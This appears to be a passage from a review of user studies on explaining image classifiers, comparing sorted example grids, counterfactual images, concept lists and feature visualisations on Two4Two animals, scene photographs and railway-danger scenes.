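| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |

The last column gives the share of variation in the score changes explained by a straight-line relationship with the attribute. It is high for colour because making an animal redder usually pushes the score towards Stretchy. Bending the animal also moves the score, but in no consistent direction.

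Sixt and colleagues counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. The answers for shape and posture are debatable. Turning the animal changed the score more than altering its blocks did, and bending it flipped almost as many predictions. Only R² clearly separates shape from posture, and it can miss nonlinear effects, such as a rotation that matters only at certain angles. A participant could therefore reasonably call posture relevant.

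### Three ways to show fifty images

Each participant saw one of three displays. All three had ten rows of five images and were about the same network, which classified 96.7 per cent of new pictures correctly.

The example baseline was a grid of animal images sorted by the network's score. Its five columns ran from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other. Participants could look down a column to see what its animals had in common and along a row to see what changed. The grid needs no access to the inside of the network. *VLSlice* (2023) also used a score-sorted list of images as its baseline, because practitioners often inspect models that way.

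The second display used counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to give a different output. The network processes a picture *x* into features *z* = φ(*x*) through steps that can also run backwards, so it can turn any set of features back into a picture. Its score is a weighted sum of the features, *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*. To make a counterfactual, the researchers added a multiple α of the weights to the features and ran the network in reverse:

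x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

Adding α*w* to the features changes the score by α*w*ᵀ*w*. With two features and weights of (3, 4), for example, *w*ᵀ*w* is 25. Raising the score from −2 to +3 takes an α of 0.2, which moves the features by (0.6, 0.8). Each row of the display showed one animal morphing from Peeky to Stretchy in this way. Each row is a per-example explanation, so participants had to generalise from ten rows.

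For the concept display, Sixt and colleagues adapted a method by Ruihan Zhang and colleagues that factorises a layer's activations, as *CRAFT* does. They changed it to allow negative numbers. They extracted ten concepts from a layer about halfway through the network and kept the five that correlated most with the score. Each concept took up two rows, one for each direction of its effect, with the matching region highlighted in every image. The highlights were coarse because the layer divides a picture into only an 8 by 8 grid.

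### The results

The researchers registered their predictions and main statistical tests before collecting data. They expected people to do better with counterfactuals than with the grid, and worse with concepts, because highlighting can't separate properties that occupy the same part of a picture.

They first checked that the grid left room for improvement. Of 43 people who used it, 86 per cent recognised that the legs mattered, but only 49 per cent recognised that colour did. In 2021, a similar share, 43 per cent of 30 participants, had found a colour bias with an earlier version of the dataset.

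The main study recruited 240 people with academic degrees through Prolific, 80 for each display. After watching three tutorial videos and passing comprehension tests, they judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant or irrelevant "for the system" and gave a written reason. They earned a bonus of 40 pence for each correct answer. The researchers decided against asking whether the network was fit for use because some people in pilot studies approved a network they knew was biased.

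Two annotators removed people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. This left 192 participants: 71 in the grid group, 62 in the counterfactual group and 59 in the concept group. The table shows the share who answered correctly. Each question had only two possible answers, so readers can also work out from the concept group's scores how many of its members called each attribute relevant.

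| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted grid | Counter-factuals | Concepts | Concept group answering "relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% | 46% |
| Animal colour | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% | 32% |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% | 32% |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% | 68% |
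| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% | 52% |

(The paper's text puts the overall figure for concepts at 31.7 per cent, but the five attributes average 32.2.)

The difference between concepts and the grid is far too large to be due to chance. The exclusions can't explain it either, although the annotators removed 21 people from the concept group and only nine from the grid group. Even if all 21 had answered every question correctly and all nine had got everything wrong, the concept group would still have averaged 50 per cent and the grid group 72. The debatable status of shape and posture doesn't matter much, since the concept group also averaged 32 per cent on the other three attributes.

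### How people came to score below chance

People who learn nothing from an explanation should score about 50 per cent on this test. Someone who called every attribute relevant would get 60 per cent, and someone who called them all irrelevant would get 40. The concept group scored lower than all of these. Its members called attributes relevant about as often as the grid group did (52 per cent of the time, compared with 54), but they chose the wrong attributes. Most of them said that the network used the background and the animal's posture, and ignored the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks. They were split about evenly on the legs.

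Their written reasons help explain this. Many participants expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and in every image. One wrote that if the legs mattered, the display should have highlighted only the legs and the nearest blocks of the spine, but "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Someone who reasons this way would conclude that the network's most important feature is irrelevant.

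The tutorial may have encouraged this expectation, because its videos taught each display with idealised explanations that the researchers made by hand. The real highlights were much messier.

The same way of reading highlights could also explain participants' answers about the background. A coarse highlight that covers the whole animal will often include some of the area around it. Participants who took anything highlighted as evidence would count the background as relevant, and 20 people in the concept group justified answers by how often they had seen evidence for a feature. Sixt and colleagues didn't test this explanation, though, and the comments they quote give little indication of why so many people chose posture.

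Colour and shape are difficult for a different reason. Both belong to the same blocks, so a highlight, which marks only the place, cannot separate them. As one participant put it, "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". To decide between them, people had to compare the highlighted animals in a row. Participants in all three groups tended to assume that a relevant feature must fit every image, so many would have ruled out colour if a row contained both red and blue animals. Most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. One person in the grid group rejected colour because "there are blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals".

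### Was it a fair test of concepts?

The concepts may have been poor explanations of the network. Their correlations with the score ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, so each accounted for between 4 and 12 per cent of its variation. They were the best five of ten, from a single layer, and nobody established that any of them corresponded to legs, colour or shape. Participants may have read the display reasonably and still answered wrongly because it contained little of the right information. Even though the researchers knew what the network relied on, the experiment can't show whether the explanations were unfaithful to the network or failed to communicate what it had learned.

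Unlike the grid and the counterfactuals, the concepts also weren't arranged by the network's score. Sixt and colleagues considered arranging them by class, but decided against it because the correlations were so weak that a "more Peeky" column would have included Stretchies. In the wolf experiment, by contrast, people with concepts also saw the network's prediction for every training photograph. The experiment with invented animals shows that these concepts are a bad replacement for sorted examples, but it didn't test the two together.

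Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures to challenge existing methods, and they deliberately chose overlapping properties, which are hard to show with highlights. The choice is fair in itself, because real photographs contain such properties too. The researchers give the example of race and gender in pictures of faces. But the choice limits how far the result extends, because viewers learn less from a highlighted location here than they do when it marks the snow in the wolf photographs.

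The grid probably worked better because the pictures were artificial. They vary in only a few ways, and the questions named the five attributes to consider. Someone inspecting a classifier of real photographs would first have to think of candidate attributes, and fifty photographs could differ in hundreds of ways. Schüßler recommends example images to practitioners because they are easy to produce and hard to outperform, but he is unsure whether the grid would work as well with many classes.

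The grid has another weakness. Sorting by score shows which attributes vary with the output, whether or not they influence it. If the network had ignored shape, the outer columns would still have contained mostly cubic animals on one side and mostly round ones on the other, because shape is correlated with leg position in the data, and most people would have called shape relevant. This test couldn't expose the weakness because it included no attribute that was linked to the class but unused by the network, like the colour of the bars in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. People were right about shape here, because the network had learned that bias. But 93 per cent of the grid group identified shape and only 59 per cent identified colour, although the network relied more on colour. This suggests that people noticed what was easy to see in the pictures.

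### Showing a change instead of a region

Counterfactual images can separate colour from shape because people see the animal turn red or its blocks become round. Everyone who saw these images recognised that the legs mattered, and 82 per cent found the colour bias, compared with 59 per cent of the grid group. The differences between the groups for both legs and colour were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although the researchers hadn't preregistered these comparisons.

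The overall advantage over the grid was less than four points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). It was small partly because counterfactuals made people worse at judging the background. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure what changed along each row. On scales where the full range is about 1, leg position changed by 0.66 on average, shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and the background by only 0.05. Yet 21 participants noticed the background changing. Twelve concluded it was relevant, while nine decided the change was too slight to matter.

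These participants had seen a real change and misjudged its importance. Images that faithfully show everything that changes with the score include small changes, and viewers need some way to tell which ones they can ignore. Showing a measurement like the one from the second network beside the images might have helped.

The obvious way to improve concept explanations is to name the property as well as the place. A list with the entry "red body, counts towards Stretchy" would have answered the colour question directly, but the test would have been too easy because participants would only have had to copy the answer. Concepts could also be built from counterfactuals. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues describe a method called CDCT, which generates sequences of images that gradually change a classifier's output, then trains another network on them to find changes that recur across many pictures.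 This would give a class-level explanation in the format that worked best for colour, but the experiment with invented animals provides no evidence about whether people would understand it.

### Known answers without participants

Two4Two is well suited to testing such methods. Sixt and colleagues published the pictures, the network, the videos and the questionnaire, and estimated that comparing one new method with the grid would cost about £1,400. Other groups don't appear to have used these materials. Of the 12 experiments from 2016 to 2023 that Schüßler reviews, only the one by Sixt and colleagues uses the dataset.

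Researchers have instead created new synthetic pictures to check explanations automatically. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses drawings of birds with removable parts, so that software can compare an explanation with each part's effect on the network's output. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) tests concept vectors on pictures of simple objects with adjustable colour, shape, texture and position. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses 16 invented concepts and six known rules that determine the class.

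These checks can catch the faithfulness problem that complicates the result for Peeky and Stretchy, but an explanation can pass them and still confuse a reader. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) compared concept scores with measured effects on synthetic pictures. In a test with empty and filled shapes, the concepts the researchers expected, "empty" and "filled", were not significant, and the top concepts were "loops" and "spots". The researchers understood these at once because they had drawn the shapes, but someone who knew only that "loops" mattered might have looked for curved lines.

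## Concept lists against example images for scene classes

In the Peeky and Stretchy experiment, the concepts were highlighted regions without names or weights, and people did far better with a grid of sorted images. Ramaswamy and colleagues made concepts easier to use. Their lists named and weighted each concept, and software added up the weights. Even so, the predictions from the lists were right about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw ten example images per class.

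### From a list of weights to a prediction

The classifier, a ResNet18 network, assigns each photograph to one of 365 kinds of scene. Like the "bedroom" list, the lists in the study come from a formula fitted to predict the network's output from labels for the objects in each photograph. A penalty on the formula's weights makes many of them zero, and a stronger penalty gives a shorter list.

The instructions for participants explained "golf course" with six weighted concepts. Grass (2.61), sky (1.85) and person (1.03) count towards the class, while building (−1.94), wall (−1.75) and road (−0.87) count against it. A photograph's golf-course total is the sum of the weights of the concepts in it, plus a constant of 3.71 that balances the totals of different classes. A photograph with grass and sky, and none of the other concepts, gets 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. A photograph with a building,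 sky, a person and a road gets −1.94 + 1.85 + 1.03 − 0.87 + 3.71 = 3.78. The class "street" has its own weights, which give this second photograph 5.83, so according to the explanations the network is more likely to answer "street" than "golf course".

The explanation is useful only if people identify the concepts correctly. Someone who mistook a patch of weeds in the street photograph for grass would raise the golf-course total to 6.39, which would lead them to the wrong class unless grass also counts towards "street".

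### Ticking concepts and guessing scenes

The participants were 125 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Those in the concept groups got a checklist of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they saw in each photograph. The screen showed running totals for four classes, identified only by letters, and participants then chose the class they thought the network would predict. The remaining group had no checklist and instead compared each photograph with ten examples that the network had assigned to each class. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

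All the groups judged the same photographs, half from shops, markets, towns and similar places and half from homes or hotels. Most participants judged ten photographs each. The 32-concept version proved too long and overwhelming, so the researchers gave its participants five photographs each and recruited twice as many people for it. The figures after the ± signs in the table are standard deviations.

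| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 64.8% ± 23.9 | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 63.2% ± 26.9 | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 63.6% ± 22.2 | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 46.2 seconds |
| Ten example images per class | 25 | 60.0% ± 30.2 | no checklist | 11.6 seconds |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the lists offer "little to no advantage" over examples. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, the 4.8-point gap between 8 concepts and examples has a margin of error of about 15 points. The lists could therefore still be usefully better than examples, or worse. The difference in time is much clearer, since people took four times as long with the longest list as with the examples.

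A bigger problem is that the researchers calculated the concept groups' accuracy from the ticks, counting the class with the highest total as the prediction. Participants also chose a class themselves, but the paper doesn't report how often those choices were right. Someone who ticked carefully and never looked at a weight would have scored full marks, and so would a program that recognises objects. For these groups, the study measured whether people can find concepts in a photograph, not whether they learned which concepts matter to the network. People in the example group had to work out the answer for themselves, so the 60 per cent comes from a real simulation test, unlike the 64.8 per cent.

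The choice of photographs also favoured the lists. The researchers used only photographs for which the list, applied to the correct labels, gives the network's actual prediction. Anyone whose ticks matched the labels would have scored 100 per cent, so the missing 35 points come entirely from mismatches between ticks and labels. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of list length, but in practice the list's own mistakes would come on top. (Photographs that fit the formula may also be typical of their class, which would have made the task easier for the example group too.)

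Recognition fell by 15 points between the shortest and longest lists, yet accuracy hardly changed, probably because the additional concepts on a long list carry little weight. In one of the 32-concept explanations, the weights ranged in size from 2.73 for "skyscraper" to 0.07 for "mountain", so overlooking a mountain would rarely change which class scored highest. If so, ticking the extra concepts barely helped people. The recognition figures count only the concepts people missed, not those they ticked by mistake.

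### How many concepts are too many

After the main task, participants saw bar charts showing that longer lists match more of the network's predictions, then chose the length they would prefer. A third chose 16 concepts, 28 per cent chose 8, and 21 per cent chose 32. Another 12 per cent chose 4, the shortest option, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, far below the 112 to 1,197 concepts that earlier methods used.

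The evidence for that number is thin. Nobody did the ticking task with 64 concepts, and accuracy was flat from 8 to 32, so the limit is based mainly on people's stated preferences. Recognition had already dropped by 11 points at 16 concepts. The researchers expect that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer lists than these participants did.

Later work hasn't settled on how many concepts to show. In *Clarity* (2026), participants judged whether a model was correct from its concepts alone, with supporting concepts in green and opposing ones in red. The display allowed up to 70 concepts "to not overwhelm the users". *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) illustrates single predictions with about five concepts each.

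A short list isn't necessarily much less faithful than a long one. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) varied the number of concepts that several automatic methods extracted. For four of them, including CRAFT, adding concepts improved faithfulness only marginally or reduced it on at least one measure. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both levelled off. However, these methods find their own concepts, while the scene lists use a fixed set of labels. Longer scene lists did match more of the network's predictions.

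### The same network with different labelled photographs

The experiment took the concept lists as given, although they depend heavily on the labelled photographs used to produce them. Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained two lists for "hockey arena" that had no concept in common, and their two lists for "corn field" shared only sky. The main concepts for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight with the ADE20k collection, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with the Pascal collection.

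The names given to individual units changed too. A unit is a small part of a network that responds to some pattern in the picture. A method called NetDissect names each unit after the concept it responds to most closely. Of 123 units, about half received very different names from the two collections (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix). One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Some units respond to several unrelated things, but only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of the concepts they were named after.

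Pascal and ADE20k contain different kinds of pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal's photographs and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room.

This undermines the claim that a class-level explanation holds across inputs. "Dog matters for corn field" may accurately describe which objects accompany the prediction in Pascal but be useless for photographs from elsewhere, and someone reading the list can't tell whether it is. Canizales and colleagues split one collection in half and compared the results, but this can't reveal the problem because both halves contain the same mix of pictures.

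Different lists can still give similar predictions, though. Fields and plants usually appear together, so a formula may include one and omit the other with little effect on the total. The direct test would be to use the list from one collection to predict the network's output on the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report such a test. They infer from the changed concepts that a list applies only to pictures like those that produced it.

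In a related check, the researchers replaced the network's last layer with a new one and trained it to reproduce the network's original predictions, using only the photographs in one collection. The new layer matched 75.7 per cent of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal. Because it could use everything the earlier layers compute, the researchers treat these figures as upper limits for a list confined to named concepts. The figure for a bird classifier was higher, at 89.3 per cent, probably because its labelled photographs resembled the ones it had learned from. The researchers therefore recommend labelled photographs that resemble the training data, but acknowledge that few large collections with concept labels exist.

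Concept vectors, which TCAV uses, have a similar weakness, because they change with the random photographs that the analyst compares with the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) showed in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random photographs, so ten times as many cut it to about a tenth. Adding photographs doesn't remove the influence of the collection they are drawn from, however. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) found in *Concept activation vectors* that a vector can depend strongly on what kind of pictures the analyst compares with the concept, a choice they describe as rather arbitrary.

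### Bathtubs that are harder to learn than bathrooms

A list that explains "bathroom" by "bathtub" suggests that the network first detects the tub and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that this is implausible if bathtubs are harder for a network to learn than bathrooms. To check, they trained simple classifiers to detect each labelled concept from a network's activations. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high when it ranks photographs containing the concept at the top, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept is.

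The median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. For a set of bird species and their features, the gap was even wider, at 2.3 against 65.9 per cent. The researchers then looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten scene classes, according to an existing method called IBD. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, and all five of its concepts scored lower:

| Concept for "bathroom" | Learnability score |
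|---|---|
| Toilet | 39.9 |
| Shower | 18.8 |
| Countertop | 12.6 |
| Bathtub | 11.1 |
| Screen door | 9.6 |

Each of the ten classes had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. But some concepts were easier than their class. "Water park" scored 38.3, while its concepts roller coaster and hot tub scored 73.0 and 59.1.

If the network can't reliably detect bathtubs, a rule about bathtubs won't hold for every photograph that contains one. A reader who sees a tub in the corner of a picture will expect it to raise the "bathroom" score, but the network may not have detected it. The weight for "bathtub", like the one for "garage door" in the fire-engine example, may reflect things that usually appear with it, such as tiles or mirrors, rather than the tub itself.

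Ramaswamy and colleagues go further and argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This is too strict, because a network could combine several unreliable signs into a reliable answer. Suppose it detects each of five bathroom fixtures correctly 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among the five would be right 84 per cent of the time. The class would then be easier to recognise than any of the concepts, even though the prediction was based on them. If a concept is hard to learn, that is a reason to test it by removing it from the picture, as in the experiments on ships without sea, but it may still matter to the prediction.

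### Photographs against synthetic images

People did nearly as well with example images as with concept lists, and took between a quarter and two-thirds of the time. Photographs have also been hard to beat as explanations of single units. The usual alternative is feature visualisation, in which software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a unit respond more strongly. The resulting synthetic image is supposed to isolate what the unit responds to. Photographs seem less precise. If the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs, a viewer can't easily tell whether the unit responds to the eyes or the whole face.

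Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images are more informative than photographs. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, either all synthetic or all photographs. They chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. The ten people in the first experiment were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 per cent with synthetic images. Guessing would give 50 per cent. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

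In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with synthetic images. Photographs still worked better when people saw just one strongly activating image, at 73 per cent against about 65. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had picked for their clear synthetic images were not significantly easier than random ones.

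*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison online with a much larger group of 260 people and found the same result. They scored 84 per cent with photographs and 65 per cent with synthetic images. But the advantage of photographs disappeared in the paper's main experiment, which used a different task. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a plain square patch covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. To do this, people need to know which part of the picture matters. They scored 66 to 68 per cent with every kind of reference image, and 60 per cent with none. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63 per cent.

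In the original experiments, both the explanations and the test photographs came from the extremes of a unit's range, so the simpler test was also easy for a reason that had little to do with understanding. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine networks. For every network, people scored higher with photographs, at around 80 per cent, than with synthetic images. For two of the networks, the researchers then used slightly less extreme test photographs, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance.

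Newer synthetic images may be better, but the evidence doesn't compare them with photographs. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) tested an improved method with 191 people, comparing two versions of it with the older synthetic images and with no images. The group without images was necessary because, in a pilot that used one way of placing the patches, people who had seen no explanation still answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly.

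These experiments support using examples as a baseline, but they provide little evidence about concept lists because they tested explanations of single units, not of classes. GoogLeNet, the network in the first two studies, has roughly seven thousand units, and someone who knows what one of them responds to still doesn't know which classes it counts towards or how much. The explanations that did worse than examples were also artificial images, whereas concept methods such as CRAFT show pieces of real photographs, which are more like the examples.

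Recent work on learned features, which combine the activity of many units, has found the same gap between recognising a pattern and predicting the response to it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) showed people photographs that strongly activated two such features. Most participants correctly named the features as "branches" and "water". They found it harder to predict how strongly different parts of new photographs would activate each feature. On average, their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water.

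## Judging concepts that are too broad or too narrow in railway scenes

When an explanation shows a concept as a set of photographs, viewers must work out which shared properties the model responds to and which differences it ignores. Two experiments from Dresden University of Technology tested how people judge such sets, using an imaginary system that recognises danger near railway tracks. Participants rated the system highest when the photographs closely matched the scene being explained. They rated it lower when the photographs did not preserve a feature relevant to danger, such as how close a person is to the tracks. But they rarely objected when the photographs repeated an irrelevant background.

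A person on the tracks is in danger whether walking or standing, so a good danger detector should ignore that difference. A concept that ignores it but keeps what makes the scene dangerous is a useful generalisation. A concept misrepresents the scene if it loses the source of the danger or consistently gets a detail wrong.

### Reading a set of five photographs

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed participants a photograph, the system's decision ("dangerous" or "not dangerous") and cut-outs from five other photographs. The screen presented the cut-outs as what the system had seen in the photograph. In real explanations of this kind, software picks cut-outs that activate the model in a similar way to the photograph. If the photograph showed a person walking on the tracks, participants saw one of these sets:

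| Type of set | What the five cut-outs show | What this suggests about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | It recognises walking on tracks, but perhaps not other ways of being there |
| Generalisation | People on tracks doing various things | It recognises people on tracks, whatever they are doing |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | It confuses walking with standing |
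| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside, across or away from tracks | It recognises walking but ignores where the tracks are |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans, with no link to tracks | It responds to clothing |

A feature probably affects the system's classification if it stays the same in all five cut-outs, and probably doesn't if it varies. If a new photograph shows someone sitting on the tracks, a viewer should expect a system with the generalised concept to classify it as dangerous, while one with the precise concept might miss it.

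But a feature can also stay the same because it is common in the collection of photographs. If the system ignores what people on tracks are doing, and half of those in the collection are walking, all five cut-outs will show walkers 3 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent are walking, this rises to 59 per cent. Viewers rarely know these proportions. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a similar problem in a language model. The sentences that most strongly activated one unit seemed to be about the meanings of song titles in one collection, but about historical events in another.

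### Precise matches against generalisations

Müller recruited 33 people, none of them chosen for railway experience. Each judged 60 photographs of six situations, such as walking towards the tracks or sitting on a platform bench. They said whether the system's decision was correct, rated its performance from 0 to 100 and explained the rating. They also gave the concept a short label. There was no real system, and Müller put the sets together by hand.

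Müller expected people to rate generalisations as highly as precise sets, and higher than sets with the wrong action. Neither prediction was right.

| Type of set | Average rating | Labels mentioning the relation to the tracks | Labels mentioning an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 62.8 | 94% | 56% |
| Generalisation | 54.8 | 94% | 37% |
| Wrong action | 56.6 | 96% | 35% |
| Wrong relation | 39.9 | 87% | 37% |
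| Irrelevant | 31.9 | 12% | 31% |

All differences in ratings were statistically significant except the one between generalisations and wrong actions. Participants clearly noticed when a set lost the relation to the tracks, since they rated these sets 23 points below precise ones. When they agreed with the system that a scene was safe, they rated sets with the wrong relation no higher than irrelevant ones.

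The labels may explain why generalisations and wrong actions got similar ratings. "Person on tracks" is a good label for a generalisation, but when a set shows people standing, it leaves out the system's mistake. Someone who gives both sets this label has no reason to rate them differently. Müller considers it possible that participants didn't notice what the people in the cut-outs were doing, but they can't have overlooked actions altogether, because they mentioned actions more often for precise sets and rated those sets higher.

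Participants may instead have assumed that the system was supposed to find the most similar photographs available. Some of their written reasons fit this idea, as they criticised sets for matching the photograph too loosely or being too mixed, but none criticised a set for matching too closely. However, only 7.2 per cent of the reasons mentioned how closely a set matched, and 4.2 per cent mentioned how mixed it was.

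Another possibility is that the precise sets were already general enough. They varied in people's identity, clothing and surroundings, and participants may not have wanted more variation.

In some scenes, actions also mattered more than the study design allowed for. When the photograph showed a person close to the tracks looking away, the "wrong action" set showed people looking at the train. Someone who has seen the train is in less danger, so participants had good reason to rate this set lower. That should have favoured the generalisations, but participants didn't rate them higher.

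The ratings depended even more on the system's decision than on the concept. Averaged over all five types of set, participants gave about 70 points when they agreed with the decision and 29 when they disagreed, a difference of 41 points, compared with 31 between precise and irrelevant sets. A decision they agreed with got 44 to 51 points even when the explanation was about clothing, while a decision they disagreed with got only 33 to 41 points when the concept matched precisely. Participants therefore rated a system that was right for the wrong reasons above one that used the right concept but reached the wrong answer, although explanations are supposed to help people catch the first kind of system.

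### Repeating an irrelevant background

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested a feature that was less likely to matter. Its photographs of trespassers all came from a railway testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only in surface details. The concept images now showed whole scenes instead of cut-outs.

The researchers varied four features: the person's distance from the tracks (more or less than a metre), direction (towards or away from them), action (walking or something else) and background. Each feature matched the classified photograph either in all five concept images or in only two or three. Suppose the photograph shows a person walking towards the tracks, less than a metre away. If everyone in the concept images is close to the tracks and facing them, but some are kneeling and the backgrounds differ, the system uses distance and direction but not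 action or background. If all five images share the photograph's background, the system also uses the background and might not recognise the same danger elsewhere.

Each of the 59 participants rated 128 examples, which covered every combination of matching and varying features. An instruction video had used the example of a dog classifier to warn them that concept images can be too similar, and that a system with such concepts might fail on other pictures.

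| Feature | Rating when it always matched | Rating when it varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants therefore noticed when relevant features were lost, and cared most about distance. They rated repeated backgrounds slightly higher than varied ones, the opposite of what the warning should have led them to do, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.10). Its margin of error is about 1.7 points, so any average preference for varied backgrounds is at most a fraction of a point. Opposite preferences weren't cancelling out on a large scale either, since the background changed the average rating by less than 5 points for 40 of the 59 participants. Of the rest, 14 preferred a repeated background and 5 preferred a varied one.

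Müller and Klausing relate these results to two common faults in trained models. An overfitted model uses irrelevant details as well as relevant ones, while a model that has learned a shortcut uses irrelevant details instead. When distance, direction and action all matched, repeating the background made no difference to the ratings, so participants didn't penalise apparent overfitting. When distance varied, they sometimes gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. The researchers conclude that people may even reward shortcuts.

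The evidence that participants rewarded the system for relying on the background is weak. The effect should have been clearest when only the background stayed the same and distance, direction and action all varied, but participants showed no significant preference in that case. They showed a preference only when the action matched, and two of the statistical interactions behind it were barely significant (p = 0.046 and p = 0.039). It is safer to conclude that participants didn't punish the system for relying on the background.

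### Overlooking a background or not minding it

Participants in the second experiment weren't asked to label the concepts or explain their ratings, so we can't tell whether they overlooked the repeated background or noticed it and didn't mind. Müller and Klausing suspect that people answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have judged which features matter for danger rather than what the system relied on, and ignored the background because it doesn't affect danger.

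Participants may also have applied habits from ordinary conversation. People explaining a difference often keep everything else constant so that the difference stands out, and participants might have thought the background was repeated for the same reason. The researchers call this idea highly speculative, although participants did distinguish more sharply between matching and varying directions when the background was constant.

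Other evidence suggests that people can recognise unwanted backgrounds when they look for them. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six computer science graduate students to find misleading concepts in real image classifiers. One type of classifier showed each concept as ten small patches from photographs. The instructions described a wolf classifier that relied on snow, and told the students to mark concepts that didn't focus on the right object. The two students who judged each trained classifier agreed, on average, on 97.9 per cent of the concepts for a bird task and 82.4 per cent for a cat and dog task.

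Agreement doesn't prove that the students were right, and six people is a very small sample. Their task was also easier than judging a railway scene, because they knew what kind of fault to look for and a patch of bamboo contains little except bamboo. CRAFT's crops in the wolf experiment likewise contained little except snow. In a railway scene, the person, the tracks and the background appear together, so viewers have to compare several images to find out what repeats.

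Müller suggests adding a caption such as "being on tracks" to tell viewers what the varied images have in common. This could make a generalisation easier to recognise, but viewers would still have to decide whether the system should generalise that way. The students who judged Enouen and Galhotra's classifiers often disagreed about concepts described in words, with average agreement of 51.4 per cent for birds and 44.8 per cent for cats and dogs.

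### Adding photographs that don't fit the concept

Both railway experiments showed only images that supposedly activated the system, so they couldn't show directly where a concept ends. If a photograph of the same person in the same setting but ten metres from the tracks didn't activate the system, it would show that distance matters and that the background alone isn't enough. The sorted grid of invented animals, which helped people more than highlighted concepts did, included examples from both sides of the decision.

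Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested examples of this kind with features from two real vision models. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many separate patterns. An evaluator saw images that strongly activated a feature and then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The two images looked similar to the vision model overall but activated the feature very differently. For one model and bird photographs, the evaluator was right 66.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding images with low activation to the examples raised this to 73.0 per cent.

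Accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points with both models and on all four photo collections. The improvement was smallest for ImageNet, a broad collection of everyday objects and animals, and generally larger for collections of closely related birds or cars, where several properties tend to occur together. But the evaluator was a language model, so the study doesn't show whether people would benefit as much.

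### Ratings in place of predictions

The railway experiments measured how people evaluate a system, not whether they can predict what it will do. The instructions in the first experiment explicitly let participants decide how much weight to give the decision and the concept, so a participant could correctly infer that the system relied on the background and still give it 80 points for a correct decision.

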